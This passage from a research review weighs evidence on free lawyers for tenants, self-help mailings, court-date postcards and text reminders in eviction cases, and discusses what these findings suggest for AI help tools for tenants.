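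The drop in evictions carried out is the least certain of the main results, and summaries disagree about it because the estimate changed between drafts. The drop was not statistically significant in the full sample in the first draft, which Princeton University (2022) summarized, but it was significant in the July 2022 revision. When Cassidy and Currie compared only cases at the same address, the drop shrank to 5.8 percentage points and was only weakly significant.

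The drop in evictions carried out is also much smaller than the drop in judgments. In 2019, marshals carried out about one eviction for every four warrants the courts issued. Some tenants with a warrant pay or settle, and others leave before the marshal comes. A 32-point drop in judgments therefore doesn't mean that 32 more tenants in every hundred kept their homes.

Most of the drop in judgments was in those based on settlements, which fell by 22.6 percentage points as a share of cases when tenants had a lawyer. The share lost because the tenant missed a later court date fell by 7.8 points. Lawyers made no difference to how many tenants lost by never answering, because tenants usually met a lawyer at their first court date, after they had answered. A self-help tool could reach tenants earlier, but to match a lawyer's effect on settlements, it would have to change what happens when a tenant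 negotiates with the landlord's lawyer.

Lawyers also added almost three months to the time between filing and judgment. Cassidy and Currie followed each address for 15 months to check whether the lawyers had only postponed evictions. Landlords filed no more new cases at those addresses than they otherwise would have, and the drop in judgments persisted. But the records contain no names, so they can't show whether the same tenant still lived there.

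The effects were larger in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with more noncitizens. In the poorer half of neighbourhoods, gaining a lawyer reduced the rate of completed evictions by 12.6 percentage points. The published abstract instead emphasizes larger effects for tenants at higher risk of an eviction judgment.

### Other estimates from the same rollout

Ellen, O'Regan, House and Brenner studied the rollout earlier, using cases from 2010 to 2019. *Do Lawyers Matter?* (2021), a summary by New York University's Furman Center, which published the study, reports that the first zip codes had more legal representation and fewer evictions carried out than those still waiting. The share of tenants who answered and came to court rose citywide from 20 percent in 2014 to 45 percent in 2019, with no clear difference where the program operated. That lack of a clear difference agrees with Cassidy and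 Currie's finding that lawyers didn't reduce failures to answer. The study is weak support for an effect on evictions, because Ellen and her colleagues called their results preliminary, and Cassidy and Currie found almost no association with outcomes when they applied a similar method to their own, later data.

Landry estimates in *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions* that the program caused a "23 percentage point decline in evictions". This can't refer to evictions carried out across all cases, because marshals carried out evictions in only 7.6 percent of cases in the targeted zip codes in 2016. The figure might describe judgments, or only the tenants who gained lawyers, in which case it would fit within Cassidy and Currie's range of 18 to 32 points.

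*Universal Access to Counsel, Housing Court Filings, and Child Mental Health* (Cassidy, Currie and colleagues, 2025) used the rollout to study children insured by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The program reduced eviction judgments in these children's families by 8 percent, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds NYC's tenant RTC improves child health, housing stability* (2025). That is close to the earlier estimate for all tenants, a reduction of 4.0 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the 2016 rate.

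The study also found that children were 1.6 times more likely to move and eight times more likely to become homeless if their family had an eviction judgment against it. Preventing a judgment therefore seems to have kept some New York families housed, although lawyers had no detectable effect on moving in the Memphis trial. The New York result probably deserves more weight because it comes from administrative records, while the Memphis result comes from a survey that fewer than half of the tenants answered.

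### Kansas City

Kansas City, Missouri, began offering lawyers to all tenants, whatever their income, in June 2022. Wang, McMurtry and Han, in *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program*, compared its cases with those in Grandview and Raytown, two towns in the same county that Kansas City almost surrounds but the program does not cover. The share of tenants with a lawyer rose from 6 to 20 percent in Kansas City and stayed near 5 percent in the two towns. Wang and colleagues estimate that the program reduced eviction judgments by 2.2 percentage points and default judgments by 0.8 percentage points.

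Because the study compares one city with only two small towns, both estimates are much less precise than its standard errors indicate. The towns had so few cases that, by a rough calculation, chance alone could move either estimate by about 3 points in either direction.

The estimated effect on defaults, 0.8 points, also doesn't match the study's own averages. Defaults fell from 45.9 to 37.5 percent of cases in Kansas City and from 41.5 to 37.3 percent in the two towns, which implies an effect of about 4.1 points. The statistical model adjusts only for the month, which seems unlikely to explain the difference.

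The comparison towns may have benefited from the program too. Lawyers told the researchers that judges across the county had begun to enforce a rule requiring landlords to attach the lease and a payment record to the complaint. If the towns did benefit, the study understates the program's effect. But Kansas City may have drawn lawyers away from the towns, which would make the program look better than it was.

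Tenants in both places could also use a free form-filling tool on the state's Missouri Tenant Help website. Wang and colleagues suggest the tool contributed to better results in both, but they had no data on who used it.

### Why the effects differ

Dividing the effect on all cases by the rise in representation puts the two cities on the same scale.

| Estimate | Rise in tenants with a lawyer | Change in eviction judgments, all cases | Implied effect of gaining a lawyer |
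|---|---|---|---|
| New York, as the court recorded it | 12.4 points | −4.0 points | −32 points |
| New York, if records miss 45 percent of lawyers | 22.5 points | −4.0 points | −18 points |
| Kansas City | 14.4 points | −2.2 points | −16 points |

The Kansas City figure is so uncertain that the two cities may not differ. The Memphis trial's estimate of the effect of having a lawyer, a drop of 22.5 points, lies between the New York figures. If the differences are real, several features of the programs could explain them.

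Cities differ in how tenants get a lawyer. In New York, court staff referred tenants to lawyers in the courthouse, so the program mostly reached people who had already answered the case and come to court. Kansas City tenants apply online or by phone. In a simple comparison, New York tenants with and without lawyers differed by only 7 points in judgments, much less than the estimated effect of gaining a lawyer. Tenants who found lawyers may have had harder cases than the rest, whereas the usual concern is that lawyers choose cases they expect to win.

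Local law also affects outcomes. In New York, a tenant who pays all the rent owed ends a nonpayment case and cancels any warrant, so having more time to find the money helps. Many tenants there also have regulated rents, which give a lawyer more defences to raise. In Kansas City's county, landlords won 99 percent of cases filed between 2006 and 2016, according to Wang and colleagues.

Rent aid may affect tenants' outcomes as much as the law does. Missouri stopped taking applications for pandemic rent aid in January 2023, eight months after the Kansas City program began, while New York offered emergency grants for overdue rent throughout the period Cassidy and Currie studied. In Memphis, most of the lawyers' effect disappeared when rent aid ended. Nobody has tested whether this also happened in Kansas City.

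Lawyers also can't do as much on each case when they have more cases. Kansas City's lawyers take two to four new cases a week, or roughly 100 to 200 a year. A 2023 report from New York's court system recommended a limit of 48, according to KEYT's *When tenants have a right to counsel in eviction cases*, a republished investigation. New York lawyers had routinely taken more than 60.

### Rights without enough lawyers

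New York's early results come from a program that covered a small part of the city. The city extended the program to all eligible tenants in March 2020, when an eviction moratorium had stopped most cases. The cases returned after the moratorium ended in January 2022.

*The Expansion of New York City's Right to Counsel Program* (Salant, Internicola and DiSalvo, 2025), a report from the city's Independent Budget Office, estimates that eligible cases rose 222 percent, from about 15,700 in 2019 to 50,500 in 2024. Spending rose 129 percent. More than half of tenants with eligible cases now don't get full representation.

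The New York City Comptroller's *Evictions Up, Representation Down* (2025) reports that the share of tenants with full representation fell from 71 percent in mid-2021 to 42 percent in mid-2024. In the Bronx, it fell from 81 to 31 percent. The citywide monthly rate was 30 percent in March 2025. The mid-2021 peak came when few cases were moving through the courts, so it was not a realistic guide to what the program could sustain.

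In 2024, more than half of the tenants the program served got only a single consultation, called "brief assistance", compared with 10 percent between 2017 and 2019. The city has since moved these consultations from the courthouse to a helpline. Cassidy and Currie measured the effect of having a lawyer in the case, so their results don't show whether a single consultation helps. Tenants who get only a consultation are plausible users of AI tools, because they have a case and some advice but nobody to represent them.

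Chance partly decides which tenants get a lawyer. A Bronx legal aid manager said in the investigation KEYT republished that about 80 households have their first conference on the same day, and that her team can take only the first 20 on the days it covers. Researchers could compare tenants whose conferences fell on well-staffed days with those whose conferences fell on poorly staffed days to estimate how much a lawyer affects outcomes under current caseloads.

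More money would fix only part of the shortage. Legal aid groups told the city they needed at least $351 million more for 2024 and received $36.6 million. Some of them also lose between 20 and 55 percent of their staff in a year, so hiring alone may not keep up. Cases now take longer too. Among cases in which the tenant appeared, 54 percent of those filed between January 2023 and June 2024 reached a first major decision within six months, down from 93 percent earlier. In 2023 the city also stopped counting cases carried over from the previous year towards the groups' contracts, although the lawyers still had to finish them.

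More lawyers in the courthouse also wouldn't reach the tenants who stay away. In 2023 and 2024, about half of New York tenants with an eviction case never appeared in court. In Kansas City, one legal aid group said it turned away nearly 30 percent of requests. If the other groups turned away the same share, roughly 70 percent of tenants with cases there never asked for a lawyer. A chatbot isn't limited to a set number of appointments, but tenants who don't look for free legal help may not look for a chatbot either.

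### Evaluations without a comparison group

Cities and their consultants often measure these programs by what happened to the tenants they served. New York's Office of Civil Justice reported that 89 percent of tenants with full representation in fiscal year 2024 stayed in their homes, and the Comptroller cites this as evidence that the program is "incredibly effective". But the figure doesn't measure how many of them would have stayed without a lawyer.

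That number could be high. In the zip codes that New York targeted, more than 92 percent of cases in 2016 ended without a marshal carrying out an eviction, even though fewer than one tenant in ten had a lawyer. The 92 percent isn't directly comparable to the 89 percent, because some of those tenants moved out on their own. Still, the 89 percent could reflect a large effect of having a lawyer or almost none.

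The trend in this figure is also misleading. The Comptroller's table shows the share of households that stayed rising from 81 percent in 2018 to 89 percent, but the 2018 counts in the same table, 7,847 households that stayed and 1,497 that left, give 84 percent.

Comparing a city only with its own past can overstate the effect of providing lawyers. Eviction judgments in Kansas City fell from 60.7 to 50.9 percent of cases after the program began, but they also fell by 8 points in Grandview and Raytown, which didn't have the program.

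Estimates of savings have the same weakness. In 2016 the consulting firm Stout projected that lawyers for tenants would save New York $320 million a year, mostly in shelter and housing costs. The investigation republished by KEYT still cites that figure. Any such projection depends on how many tenants would have entered a shelter if they had not had a lawyer, which can't be determined from the files of tenants who had one. These evaluations are useful for learning whom a program served and what those tenants wanted, but not for estimating the program's effect.

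### Higher rents

When a lawyer delays an eviction, the landlord may go without rent in the meantime. Collinson and colleagues tested whether New York landlords passed this cost on. They compared StreetEasy rental listings on either side of a border between zip codes that joined the program at different times.

In areas where the program had started, listed rents rose by an extra $6 to $17 a month within one year and $22 to $38 (0.9 to 1.6 percent) within two. The increases were larger where evictions were more common, as would be expected if the program caused them. The credit scores of people moving in didn't change, so landlords probably hadn't become more selective about tenants.

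Collinson and colleagues then asked whether tenants gained or lost overall. They counted as benefits the extra months of housing while a case is open and the effects on income and homelessness of avoiding an eviction judgment. They gave this help extra value because it tends to arrive when a tenant's earnings have dropped. They weighed these benefits against the higher rent and concluded that the program left tenants worse off by an average of nearly $12 a month per household.

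Such a small rent increase can outweigh a large benefit in court because many more people pay it than face eviction cases. For example, an extra $22 a month costs 1,000 households $264,000 a year. If 55 of them face an eviction case that year, about the national rate, the program has to be worth $4,800 per case for tenants to break even.

The evidence that rents rose is fairly good. Collinson and colleagues found similar increases in Connecticut after it introduced a right to counsel. Landry found no significant increase from the same New York rollout, but a study can easily miss a change of about 1 percent. A more serious objection is that listed rents apply to new leases. Tenants who don't move, or who have city-regulated rents, may not pay the increase for years, if at all.

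The conclusion about tenants' overall welfare is less certain. Collinson and colleagues acknowledge that their exact figures depend on the model. They calculate that tenants would be better off overall if the benefits in court were more than twice as large or the rent increase were less than half as large.

The calculation also seems to leave out some benefits. Leifheit and colleagues, in *Tenant Right-to-Counsel and Adverse Birth Outcomes in New York, New York*, linked the program to a drop of 0.96 percentage points in adverse birth outcomes among parents insured by Medicaid. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, Cassidy and colleagues found that eviction judgments made children 53 percent more likely to need mental health care. Tenants in Memphis also valued lawyers for reducing stress, even when a lawyer barely changed the result. Including these benefits could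 plausibly turn a loss of $12 a month into a gain, but nobody has added them up.

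## Randomized trials of self-help materials and court reminders

Free lawyers mostly help tenants who come to court, but about half of New York tenants with an eviction case in 2023 and 2024 never did. A letter or text message can reach many of them cheaply. Researchers have run three randomized trials of such messages in American eviction courts and planned a fourth, much larger one. These trials are the closest precedent for AI help, because in both cases the tenant gets information and has to act on it alone. Two of the messages brought more tenants to court, although one result is still preliminary. The third, which offered a self-help website that did much of what tenants now ask of a chatbot, did not raise attendance and may have harmed some tenants.

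### A self-help website in Arizona

Daniel Bernal and Andy Yuan ran the earliest trial in Pima County, Arizona, and published it as *The Limits of Self-Help* (2025). Bernal had spent a summer watching eviction hearings in the state, and wrote in Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies* that most tenants did not come to court and that only a handful had had a lawyer the year before. Tenants who came, like the one with the broken air conditioning described earlier, usually couldn't turn their story into a legal claim.

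Evicted tenants tried early versions of the self-help materials, a larger group of Arizona tenants tested three prototypes online, and legal aid lawyers helped work out the legal logic. The team also translated everything into Spanish. Student interns then mailed the materials to tenants facing eviction, in a study planned to last four months. Each mailing contained a link to a website where tenants could look up their case, sign up for text reminders, check which defences applied, and generate an answer or counterclaim.

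Mailing self-help materials to tenants had no overall effect on attendance or case outcomes, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). An earlier analysis, Bernal's *Eviction by Design* (2019), also found no improvement, and it found that tenants who were sent the materials were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money.

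The published article reports that two groups of tenants did worse if they got the mailing. Hispanic tenants were more likely to face a writ. Tenants of corporate landlords were less likely to have the landlord drop the case, more likely to face a writ, and owed more rent. The coalition's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The coalition campaigns for lawyers rather than self-help, and its summary's title says self-help "caused harm", which is too strong for subgroup results.

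These results are stronger evidence if Bernal and Yuan chose the groups before they saw the data. Researchers who split tenants by ethnicity, landlord and neighbourhood, and check several outcomes for each group, will find some significant differences by chance. Twenty such comparisons produce one on average even if the mailing had no effect. Bernal's description of the plan, written a month before the mailings began, lists attendance, case outcomes, what tenants said in court and how fair they thought the process was. Neither that description nor the abstract of the 2019 analysis mentions comparing tenants by ethnicity or landlord. The groups may still have been planned, since neither text is a formal analysis plan, but it is safer to treat the results as a hypothesis for another trial to test.

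The overall null result may simply reflect that few tenants used the website. Bernal and Hagan (2020), in *Redesigning Justice Innovation*, use the Arizona project as a case study and report that the first versions went "largely unused". They say limited money, time and staff kept the design process from meeting their recommendations. Low use is common for such tools, and they cite Rechtwijzer, a Dutch online dispute resolution platform that closed for lack of users.

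A trial can miss even a large benefit if few people use the help it offers. If one in ten tenants who got the letter used the website, and using it raised their chance of a dismissal by 20 percentage points, the letter would raise the whole group's dismissal rate by only 2 points. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 7,500 tenants in each group to detect that difference reliably if a quarter of cases normally ended in dismissal. The Arizona result is therefore good evidence that mailing a link achieves little, but weaker evidence about the website's effect on people who used it.

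### Whether resistance replaced settlement

Bernal and Yuan suggest that the materials led some tenants to fight their cases when they would have done better to settle. Many landlords file an eviction case to collect rent and drop it once the tenant pays or agrees to a plan. A tenant who has read about defences may hold out instead. If the defence is too weak to win, the landlord may stop bargaining and ask for a writ.

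The harm appeared among tenants who had the most to lose by not settling, as would be expected if this is right. Without the materials, tenants of corporate landlords were 5 percentage points (18.6 percent) more likely than other tenants to have their cases dismissed, which implies dismissal rates of about 32 and 27 percent. They were also 6.2 points more likely to get a dismissal through an out-of-court settlement. Hispanic tenants likewise had more dismissals and fewer writs than other tenants.

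But this pattern could also arise by chance. If those rates come from the trial's own comparison group, and unusually many of its tenants with corporate landlords happened to have their cases dismissed, such tenants would look better off without help. The mailing would also look harmful, because treated tenants would be compared with that unusually good result. Court records from before the trial would be a better source for the first comparison.

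The explanation also implies that the mailing made tenants more active, but attendance did not rise overall. Von Geldern, who reviews the study, reports that Hispanic tenants became marginally more likely to take part in their cases, which gives the explanation some support for one of the two groups. Tenants could also have resisted without going to court, for example by turning down a payment plan over the phone.

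Low use of the website is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because a site that few people opened could not have led many tenants to decide against settling. The letter might have, since it also told tenants about their rights and options. The results could also have arisen without landlords retaliating, as Bernal and Yuan suggest some did. If a tenant waits for the hearing instead of paying beforehand, the judge has time to enter a judgment and the rent owed keeps growing. The most direct test would be to compare how many tenants in each group settled and on what terms.

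The explanation is plausible but unproven. It is still a useful warning for anyone building an AI tool, because a chatbot that lists every possible defence could encourage the same mistake. Tenants also need to know how likely each defence is to succeed and what the landlord would probably accept instead.

A generated document may also fail when the tenant has to defend it in person. According to This Is Tucson, a local news site, tenants in the Tucson area can get a follow-up trial if they raise a factual dispute, such as evidence that they owe less than the landlord claims. But if they dwell on facts that don't matter legally, the judge may never hear a valid argument. James Daube, a lawyer at Southern Arizona Legal Aid, told the site that if tenants don't contradict the landlord's claims, the court often treats that as an admission.

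### A postcard near Tacoma

Von Geldern's trial in Pierce County, Washington, had the narrower aim of getting tenants to attend one hearing, where those with low incomes could be screened for a free lawyer. The trial covered 712 first hearings scheduled between January and May 2025 in cases where the court had not yet appointed a lawyer. Five or six business days before each hearing, the team took the tenant's name and address from the court's website and randomly decided whether to send a postcard.

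The postcard told tenants to attend their hearing, explained that free legal help was available, and listed the few ways to reach a lawyer beforehand. The line "You deserve the chance to defend yourself in court" was meant to reduce shame. The postcard carried the logo of Tacomaprobono Community Lawyers, the county's main provider of free eviction lawyers, which some tenants interviewed earlier already knew and liked. It left out the hearing date and time because these often change.

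Attendance was 52.0 percent without the postcard and 60.3 percent with it, or about one extra household attending for every 12 postcards. Among hearings that actually took place, attendance was 63.3 percent without the postcard and 71.6 percent with it. Von Geldern had registered the trial in advance with attendance as the first hypothesis, so this result was not picked from many. The estimate is imprecise, and by a rough calculation the true increase could be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points.

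Von Geldern then followed the cases to see whether attendance led to other outcomes. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event with and without the postcard, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the postcard had no effect.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant attended the hearing | 1.38 | 0.037 |
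| Court screened the tenant for a free lawyer | 1.36 | 0.056 |
| Court appointed a lawyer | 1.29 | 0.111 |
| Case ended in dismissal | 1.24 | 0.178 |
| Eviction judgment | 0.85 | 0.293 |
| Eviction judgment, or an order or agreement to move out | 0.89 | 0.438 |

Von Geldern concludes that the effect weakened at each step. But the first three ratios are close together, so the postcard may have increased screening and appointments almost as much as attendance. The effects on judgments and moves look smaller, which is expected because only about 8 more tenants per 100 came to court, and a lawyer could not have kept all of them from being evicted. If a third of them avoided an eviction judgment by coming, the overall judgment rate would fall by less than 3 points. A trial of this size has a margin of error of more than 7 points, so it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

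Among the later outcomes, only the size of money judgments changed by a statistically significant amount, falling 16.7 percent, or about $1,887. This evidence is limited because it covers only the 235 cases that had a money judgment. The postcard had no clear effect on how many tenants got one, but it may have changed which tenants did, in which case the two groups would no longer be comparable.

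The postcard also could not help tenants who had already lost by not answering. An earlier study that von Geldern cites found that about a quarter of tenants in the county got an eviction judgment because they filed no answer, and about 15 percent because they missed the hearing. Most landlords there serve the papers before filing the case, so the tenant's name usually becomes public only after the deadline to answer. Any outreach that relies on court records would have the same problem. The city of Tacoma reduces this problem by barring eviction judgments until the tenant has had a chance to attend a hearing.

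Another approach is to contact people before a landlord sues. Proof Over Precedent's *Can Texts Help Secure Housing and Avoid Evictions?* describes a study that uses a text service set up after Hurricane Harvey, which now sends subscribers information about local resources and legal services. The researchers wanted to identify subscribers with insecure housing and text them help, but this reaches only people who have already signed up.

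### Text reminders in Philadelphia

Text messages, which criminal courts already use, can also repeat a reminder as the date approaches. In *Automated Court Date Reminders Reduce Warrants for Arrest*, researchers randomly assigned 4,691 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, to get texts before each court date or to get none. The texts reduced arrest warrants for missed dates. Earlier trials had mixed results, partly because many were too small. The effect may also differ in eviction cases, because a tenant who expects to lose has less reason to attend than a defendant who could be arrested for staying away.

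Kathy Bi, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, designed a trial to test whether tenants miss eviction hearings because they forget or don't know the date, or because they see no point in going. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* (Bi, 2026) describes three groups of Philadelphia tenants. The first gets no texts. The second gets texts with the date, time and place of the hearing and an explanation of what counts as appearing. The third gets the same information and is also told that tenants who appear tend to do better. The texts arrive 14, 7, 3 and 1 days before the hearing. The trial began in January 2025 and was due to end in March 2026, with 1,500 eviction filings planned for each group.

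Only preliminary results are available. In *Essays in Housing and Urban Economics*, Bi (2025) reports that the texts reduced defaults and that up to 30 percent of default judgments may be due to missing information. More tenants came to court, and landlords withdrew more cases. The Reinvestment Fund (2023) found default rates of 15 percent in Philadelphia zip codes with a right to counsel and over 22 percent elsewhere. At those rates, better information could prevent at most 4 to 7 default judgments per 100 cases. That would be a large benefit from a few text messages if the tenants ended up better off.

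Whether they did is less clear. Among cases that landlords did not withdraw, the texts reduced formal evictions within 30 days of the judgment but did not change how much tenants owed. But because the texts increased withdrawals, the remaining cases in the two groups may no longer be alike, the same problem as in the comparison of money judgments in Pierce County. A withdrawal also doesn't show whether the tenant stayed.

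The 30-day limit probably makes the benefit look more lasting than it is. Bi counts a tenant with a "pay-to-stay" agreement as evicted only if the tenant breaks it, so a tenant who makes one payment and misses the next could count as a success at 30 days and as an eviction at 90. Bi also plans to report results at 60, 90 and 120 days, which should show how much of the effect is only delay. Bi registered these outcomes in March 2026, more than a year after the trial began and after the preliminary results were out, so the registration does little to prevent choosing outcomes that already looked good.

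The more persuasive texts could also mislead tenants by telling them that people who appear in court owe their landlords less on average. That may be true, but Bi's results suggest that appearing doesn't reduce the debt. Tenants who come to court may simply have owed less to begin with. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake by presenting a difference between two groups as a benefit of going to court.

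### Sender, available help and results

Three differences between the trials could explain why the Arizona mailing failed to bring people to court.

| Trial | Who organized the message | Help available to the tenant | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | University students and researchers | Website with defences and forms, almost no lawyers | Nothing overall, possibly worse results in two groups |
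| Pierce County | Researcher and a known legal aid group | Free lawyer for low-income tenants, usually at the hearing | More attendance, no clear change in eviction judgments |
| Philadelphia, preliminary | University researcher | Free lawyers for low-income tenants in some zip codes | Fewer defaults, fewer evictions within 30 days, same debt |

Von Geldern favours the explanation that tenants see little value in defending themselves without a lawyer. This fits the results, and such a judgment would be reasonable. But every eviction summons in Washington must already mention the free lawyers and give a phone number, so the postcard's offer was not new information, and tenants in both groups should have had it. The postcard may have worked by repeating the offer at a better time and in fewer words, or because people trusted the logo. The trial can't separate these explanations because one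 postcard combined all of these features.

Philadelphia allows a cleaner test because tenants have a right to counsel in only some zip codes. Bi randomized tenants separately inside and outside those zip codes. If the texts raise attendance only where tenants can get a free lawyer, von Geldern's explanation becomes much stronger. If they raise it just as much elsewhere, a reminder alone may be enough to bring tenants to court, although it may not help them win.

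Tenants also had to do very different amounts of work to act on the messages. Those in Pierce County had to attend one hearing, and most people there did so remotely. Tenants in Philadelphia likewise only had to appear. An Arizona tenant had to open a link, find the case, choose defences, produce a document and then argue from it. AI could make some of these steps easier, for example by asking questions in plain language and explaining the answers. But it can help only tenants who start using it, and the Arizona project seems to have lost most people before that point.

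The trials also provide little evidence about housing. None has reported whether tenants were still in their homes months later. Minnesota's courts are preparing another test of text reminders that will include eviction hearings, according to J-PAL's *Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office*, but its stated focus is again whether people come to court.

### Redesigned notices in Los Angeles

Bernal has since planned a much larger trial with Aviv Caspi, covering about 20,000 cases in Los Angeles Superior Court (*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, 2026). Tenants there already get a notice about the case, but they file an answer in only about 40 percent of cases. The trial is designed to test whether a clearer notice and links to tools that make answering easier can raise that share.

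Some tenants get the current notice and others a redesigned one. Some redesigned notices also include a link to the case documents, a link for filing an answer online, or both. Half of all tenants get text reminders. This makes ten combinations with about 2,000 cases each, and the last digit of the case number determines which combination a tenant gets. The clerk numbers cases in the order landlords file them, so landlords can't easily choose the digit, and this method should work almost as well as a lottery.

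The design can separate effects that the earlier trials mixed together. For example, comparing redesigned notices with and without the filing link measures what the link adds. Some precedent suggests that the notice itself may matter. Bernal and Hagan cite a redesign of New York City's criminal court tickets that reduced missed appearances by 13 percent, which prevented about 17,000 arrest warrants a year.

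The trial is large enough to detect an increase of about 3 percentage points in the share of tenants who answer from each change to the notice, or 2 points from the texts. Effects on writs will be harder to detect. If a new notice raises the share of tenants who answer by 5 points, and one in five of those extra tenants avoids a writ as a result, the writ rate would fall by only 1 point, which the trial would probably miss. Tenants with the old notice can also ask a free chatbot about it, which may shrink the measured effect.

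The notices were planned to go out from April to September 2026, and the study was to end in December 2027. The registration, last updated in April 2026, lists no results. Besides answers, defaults, dismissals and writs, Bernal and Caspi hope to measure settlement terms, tenants' credit scores and, from mobile phone location data, how soon tenants move. Some of this depends on whether they can link the records to individual cases. With the settlement terms, they could check Bernal and Yuan's suspicion from Arizona that tenants who get more help with answering end up with fewer or worse agreements. The phone data could show whether any of the extra answers kept people in their homes.

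## Court data on tenants who answer, appear or default

Answering and appearing are the steps AI help could most easily change, because a tenant can do both without a lawyer. Reminders seem to bring more tenants to court, but this helps tenants only if appearing improves their outcomes. Simply comparing tenants who appear with those who don't can't measure this benefit, because the two groups may differ in other ways. In Philadelphia, however, whether some tenants could take part depended on chance, and those who did were less likely to have to leave their homes.

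### Tenants who arrive late in Philadelphia

Before the pandemic, Philadelphia's eviction court scheduled most cases for 8:45 in the morning, and staff recorded a default against tenants who had not arrived by then. Defaults account for more than half of the city's court-ordered evictions, according to Temple Law School's *New report* (2020). When both sides are present, the court first tries to help them settle, and a judge decides the case only if that fails.

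Bi, who also ran the Philadelphia text message trial, studied tenants who arrived late. The court's procedure gives some of them a chance to resolve their case in court and leaves others with a default, more or less at random. For example, two tenants might each arrive twenty minutes late, when the court has already entered a default against one but has not yet reached the other's case. The two probably don't differ much in motivation, income or strength of defence. If their cases end differently, the most likely reason is that only one of them got to take part.

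Appearing made these tenants 23 percentage points less likely to face a formal eviction, which Bi defines as a legal obligation to move out. Among tenants who did not appear, 99 percent faced one. Appearing also added 15 days to the time tenants could legally stay after the judgment, which averaged 21 days for those who did not appear. Some tenants won their cases, and others negotiated more flexible terms, including agreements that let them pay and stay. Appearing did not reduce what tenants owed their landlords.

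These figures imply that about three-quarters of the tenants who got to appear still faced a formal eviction. Some of the others may have left too. In the registration for the text message trial, which uses similar measures, Bi notes that about 80 percent of tenants who avoid formal eviction have an agreement with the landlord. Court records show when a landlord reports a broken agreement but not when a tenant moves, so a tenant who can't keep up the payments and leaves quietly looks the same in the records as one who stays.

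Bi suggests that reducing defaults may be as effective as giving tenants a right to counsel. The estimated effects are similar. Having a lawyer lowered eviction judgments by 22.5 points in Memphis and by 18 to 32 points in New York. But the late arrivals knew about their cases and had come to court. Tenants who never intended to come might have weaker defences or less interest in staying, and so gain less. Some late arrivals may also have met a free lawyer at court, so the 23 points may include the effect of the lawyer's help.

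The benefit of appearing probably also depends on the court. Philadelphia's court helps landlords and tenants negotiate. A tenant who appeared alone probably gained much less in a court like Albuquerque's, where landlords won almost every case.

The text message trial gives a much larger estimate. If the texts worked only by bringing tenants to court, appearing reduced the chance of eviction within 30 days by 62 percentage points, from 96 percent to 34 percent. The 23-point estimate is the better guide to the effect of appearing, because of the problems already described with withdrawn cases and the 30-day limit.

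### Answers and hearings in Pierce County

Most courts have had no such accident, so researchers have to compare tenants who answered or appeared with those who did not. Von Geldern did this for Pierce County, Washington, using 195,050 documents from 8,503 eviction cases filed between 2022 and 2024. After removing commercial cases and those with unusable data, von Geldern analysed the remaining 8,234.

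There were too many documents for a person to read in a reasonable time, so software turned the scanned pages into text. The language model GPT-4o then answered fixed questions about each relevant document, such as whether the tenant had attended the hearing. A set of rules combined the answers into a result for each case. For example, a case counted as an eviction judgment if the court had ordered a writ and no later document paused or cancelled it.

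To check the results, von Geldern read the files of 300 randomly chosen cases. The automated reading was right for 98.4 percent of the yes-or-no facts. It was least accurate, at 94 percent, on whether the court process had displaced the tenant, because that required putting several documents in order. The errors were rare and apparently unsystematic, so they could blur the results slightly but could hardly create a strong pattern.

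Tenants filed a written response in about 40 percent of cases. Tenants who responded had 40 to 48 percent lower odds of an eviction judgment than those who did not, depending on the year, after adjusting for hearing attendance, lawyers and a few features of the case. But von Geldern could not adjust for how good the tenant's defence was or whether the tenant could pay. A tenant who can pay the rent has a good reason to respond and a good chance of staying, even if the response itself has no effect. Von Geldern therefore describes the results as associations, not causal effects.

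The results for hearings show that such associations can mislead. In 2022 and 2023, attending a hearing had no clear association with eviction judgments. In 2024, tenants who attended had about twice the odds of a judgment, after the same kind of adjustments. Attending is unlikely to have become harmful. Tenants who "did not attend" include those who lost by default and those whose landlord dropped the case before any hearing. By a rough calculation, defaults without a hearing fell from about three-fifths of this group in 2022 to two-fifths in 2024. That drop alone would have improved the group's results and made attendance look worse by comparison.

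In 2022, about 37 percent of cases ended in a default without a hearing, both in Tacoma and in the rest of the county. By 2024, the share had fallen to 10 percent in Tacoma and 29 percent elsewhere in the county. Defaults fell partly because courts began to follow Tacoma's rule against entering judgment just because a tenant has not responded. If defaulting were the main reason these tenants lost their homes, eviction judgments in Tacoma should have fallen sharply too.

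The extra hearings don't seem to have reduced judgments against Tacoma tenants. Their odds of a judgment were 17 percent lower than other tenants' in 2022, before courts applied the rule consistently, and 23 percent lower in 2024, a change that chance could easily explain. The comparison may miss some of the benefit, though, because the adjustments remove any gain from attending the extra hearings or meeting a lawyer there. *No Right to Counsel* (Martin and von Geldern, 2026), a study of 970 Washington cases, similarly found that two local rules against defaults were associated with lower default rates but no measurable rise in the share of tenants with lawyers.

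### Outreach in New Orleans

Information might also help tenants who would have come to court anyway. In the summer of 2021, Jane Place Neighborhood Sustainability Initiative, a New Orleans housing group, copied new eviction filings at the clerk's office each weekday. Its staff and volunteers then tried to reach the tenants in person, by phone or by mail. They explained the court process, listed sources of legal help and rent aid, and gave some tenants a comic book guide to eviction. The organization contacted nobody on days when it was short of volunteers, which left a comparison group.

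Golio, Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *Eviction Court Outcomes and Access to Procedural Knowledge*, followed 267 of these cases through court. Courts entered eviction judgments against 30 percent of the tenants the group had contacted and 46 percent of the others. Adjusting for differences between the two sets of tenants reduced the gap to 13 percentage points. Attendance was almost the same, at 53 percent for contacted tenants and 54 percent for the others. Golio and colleagues infer that contacted tenants may have come better prepared.

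If so, this is encouraging for AI tools, which can explain the same things at any hour. But the comparison group had only 50 cases, and by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 25 points. Oddly, a voicemail was associated with an 18-point drop in judgments, but a conversation at the tenant's door with a drop of only 2 points. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only 16 such conversations, or tenants whose phone numbers appeared on the filing, about a third of the total, may have had easier cases.

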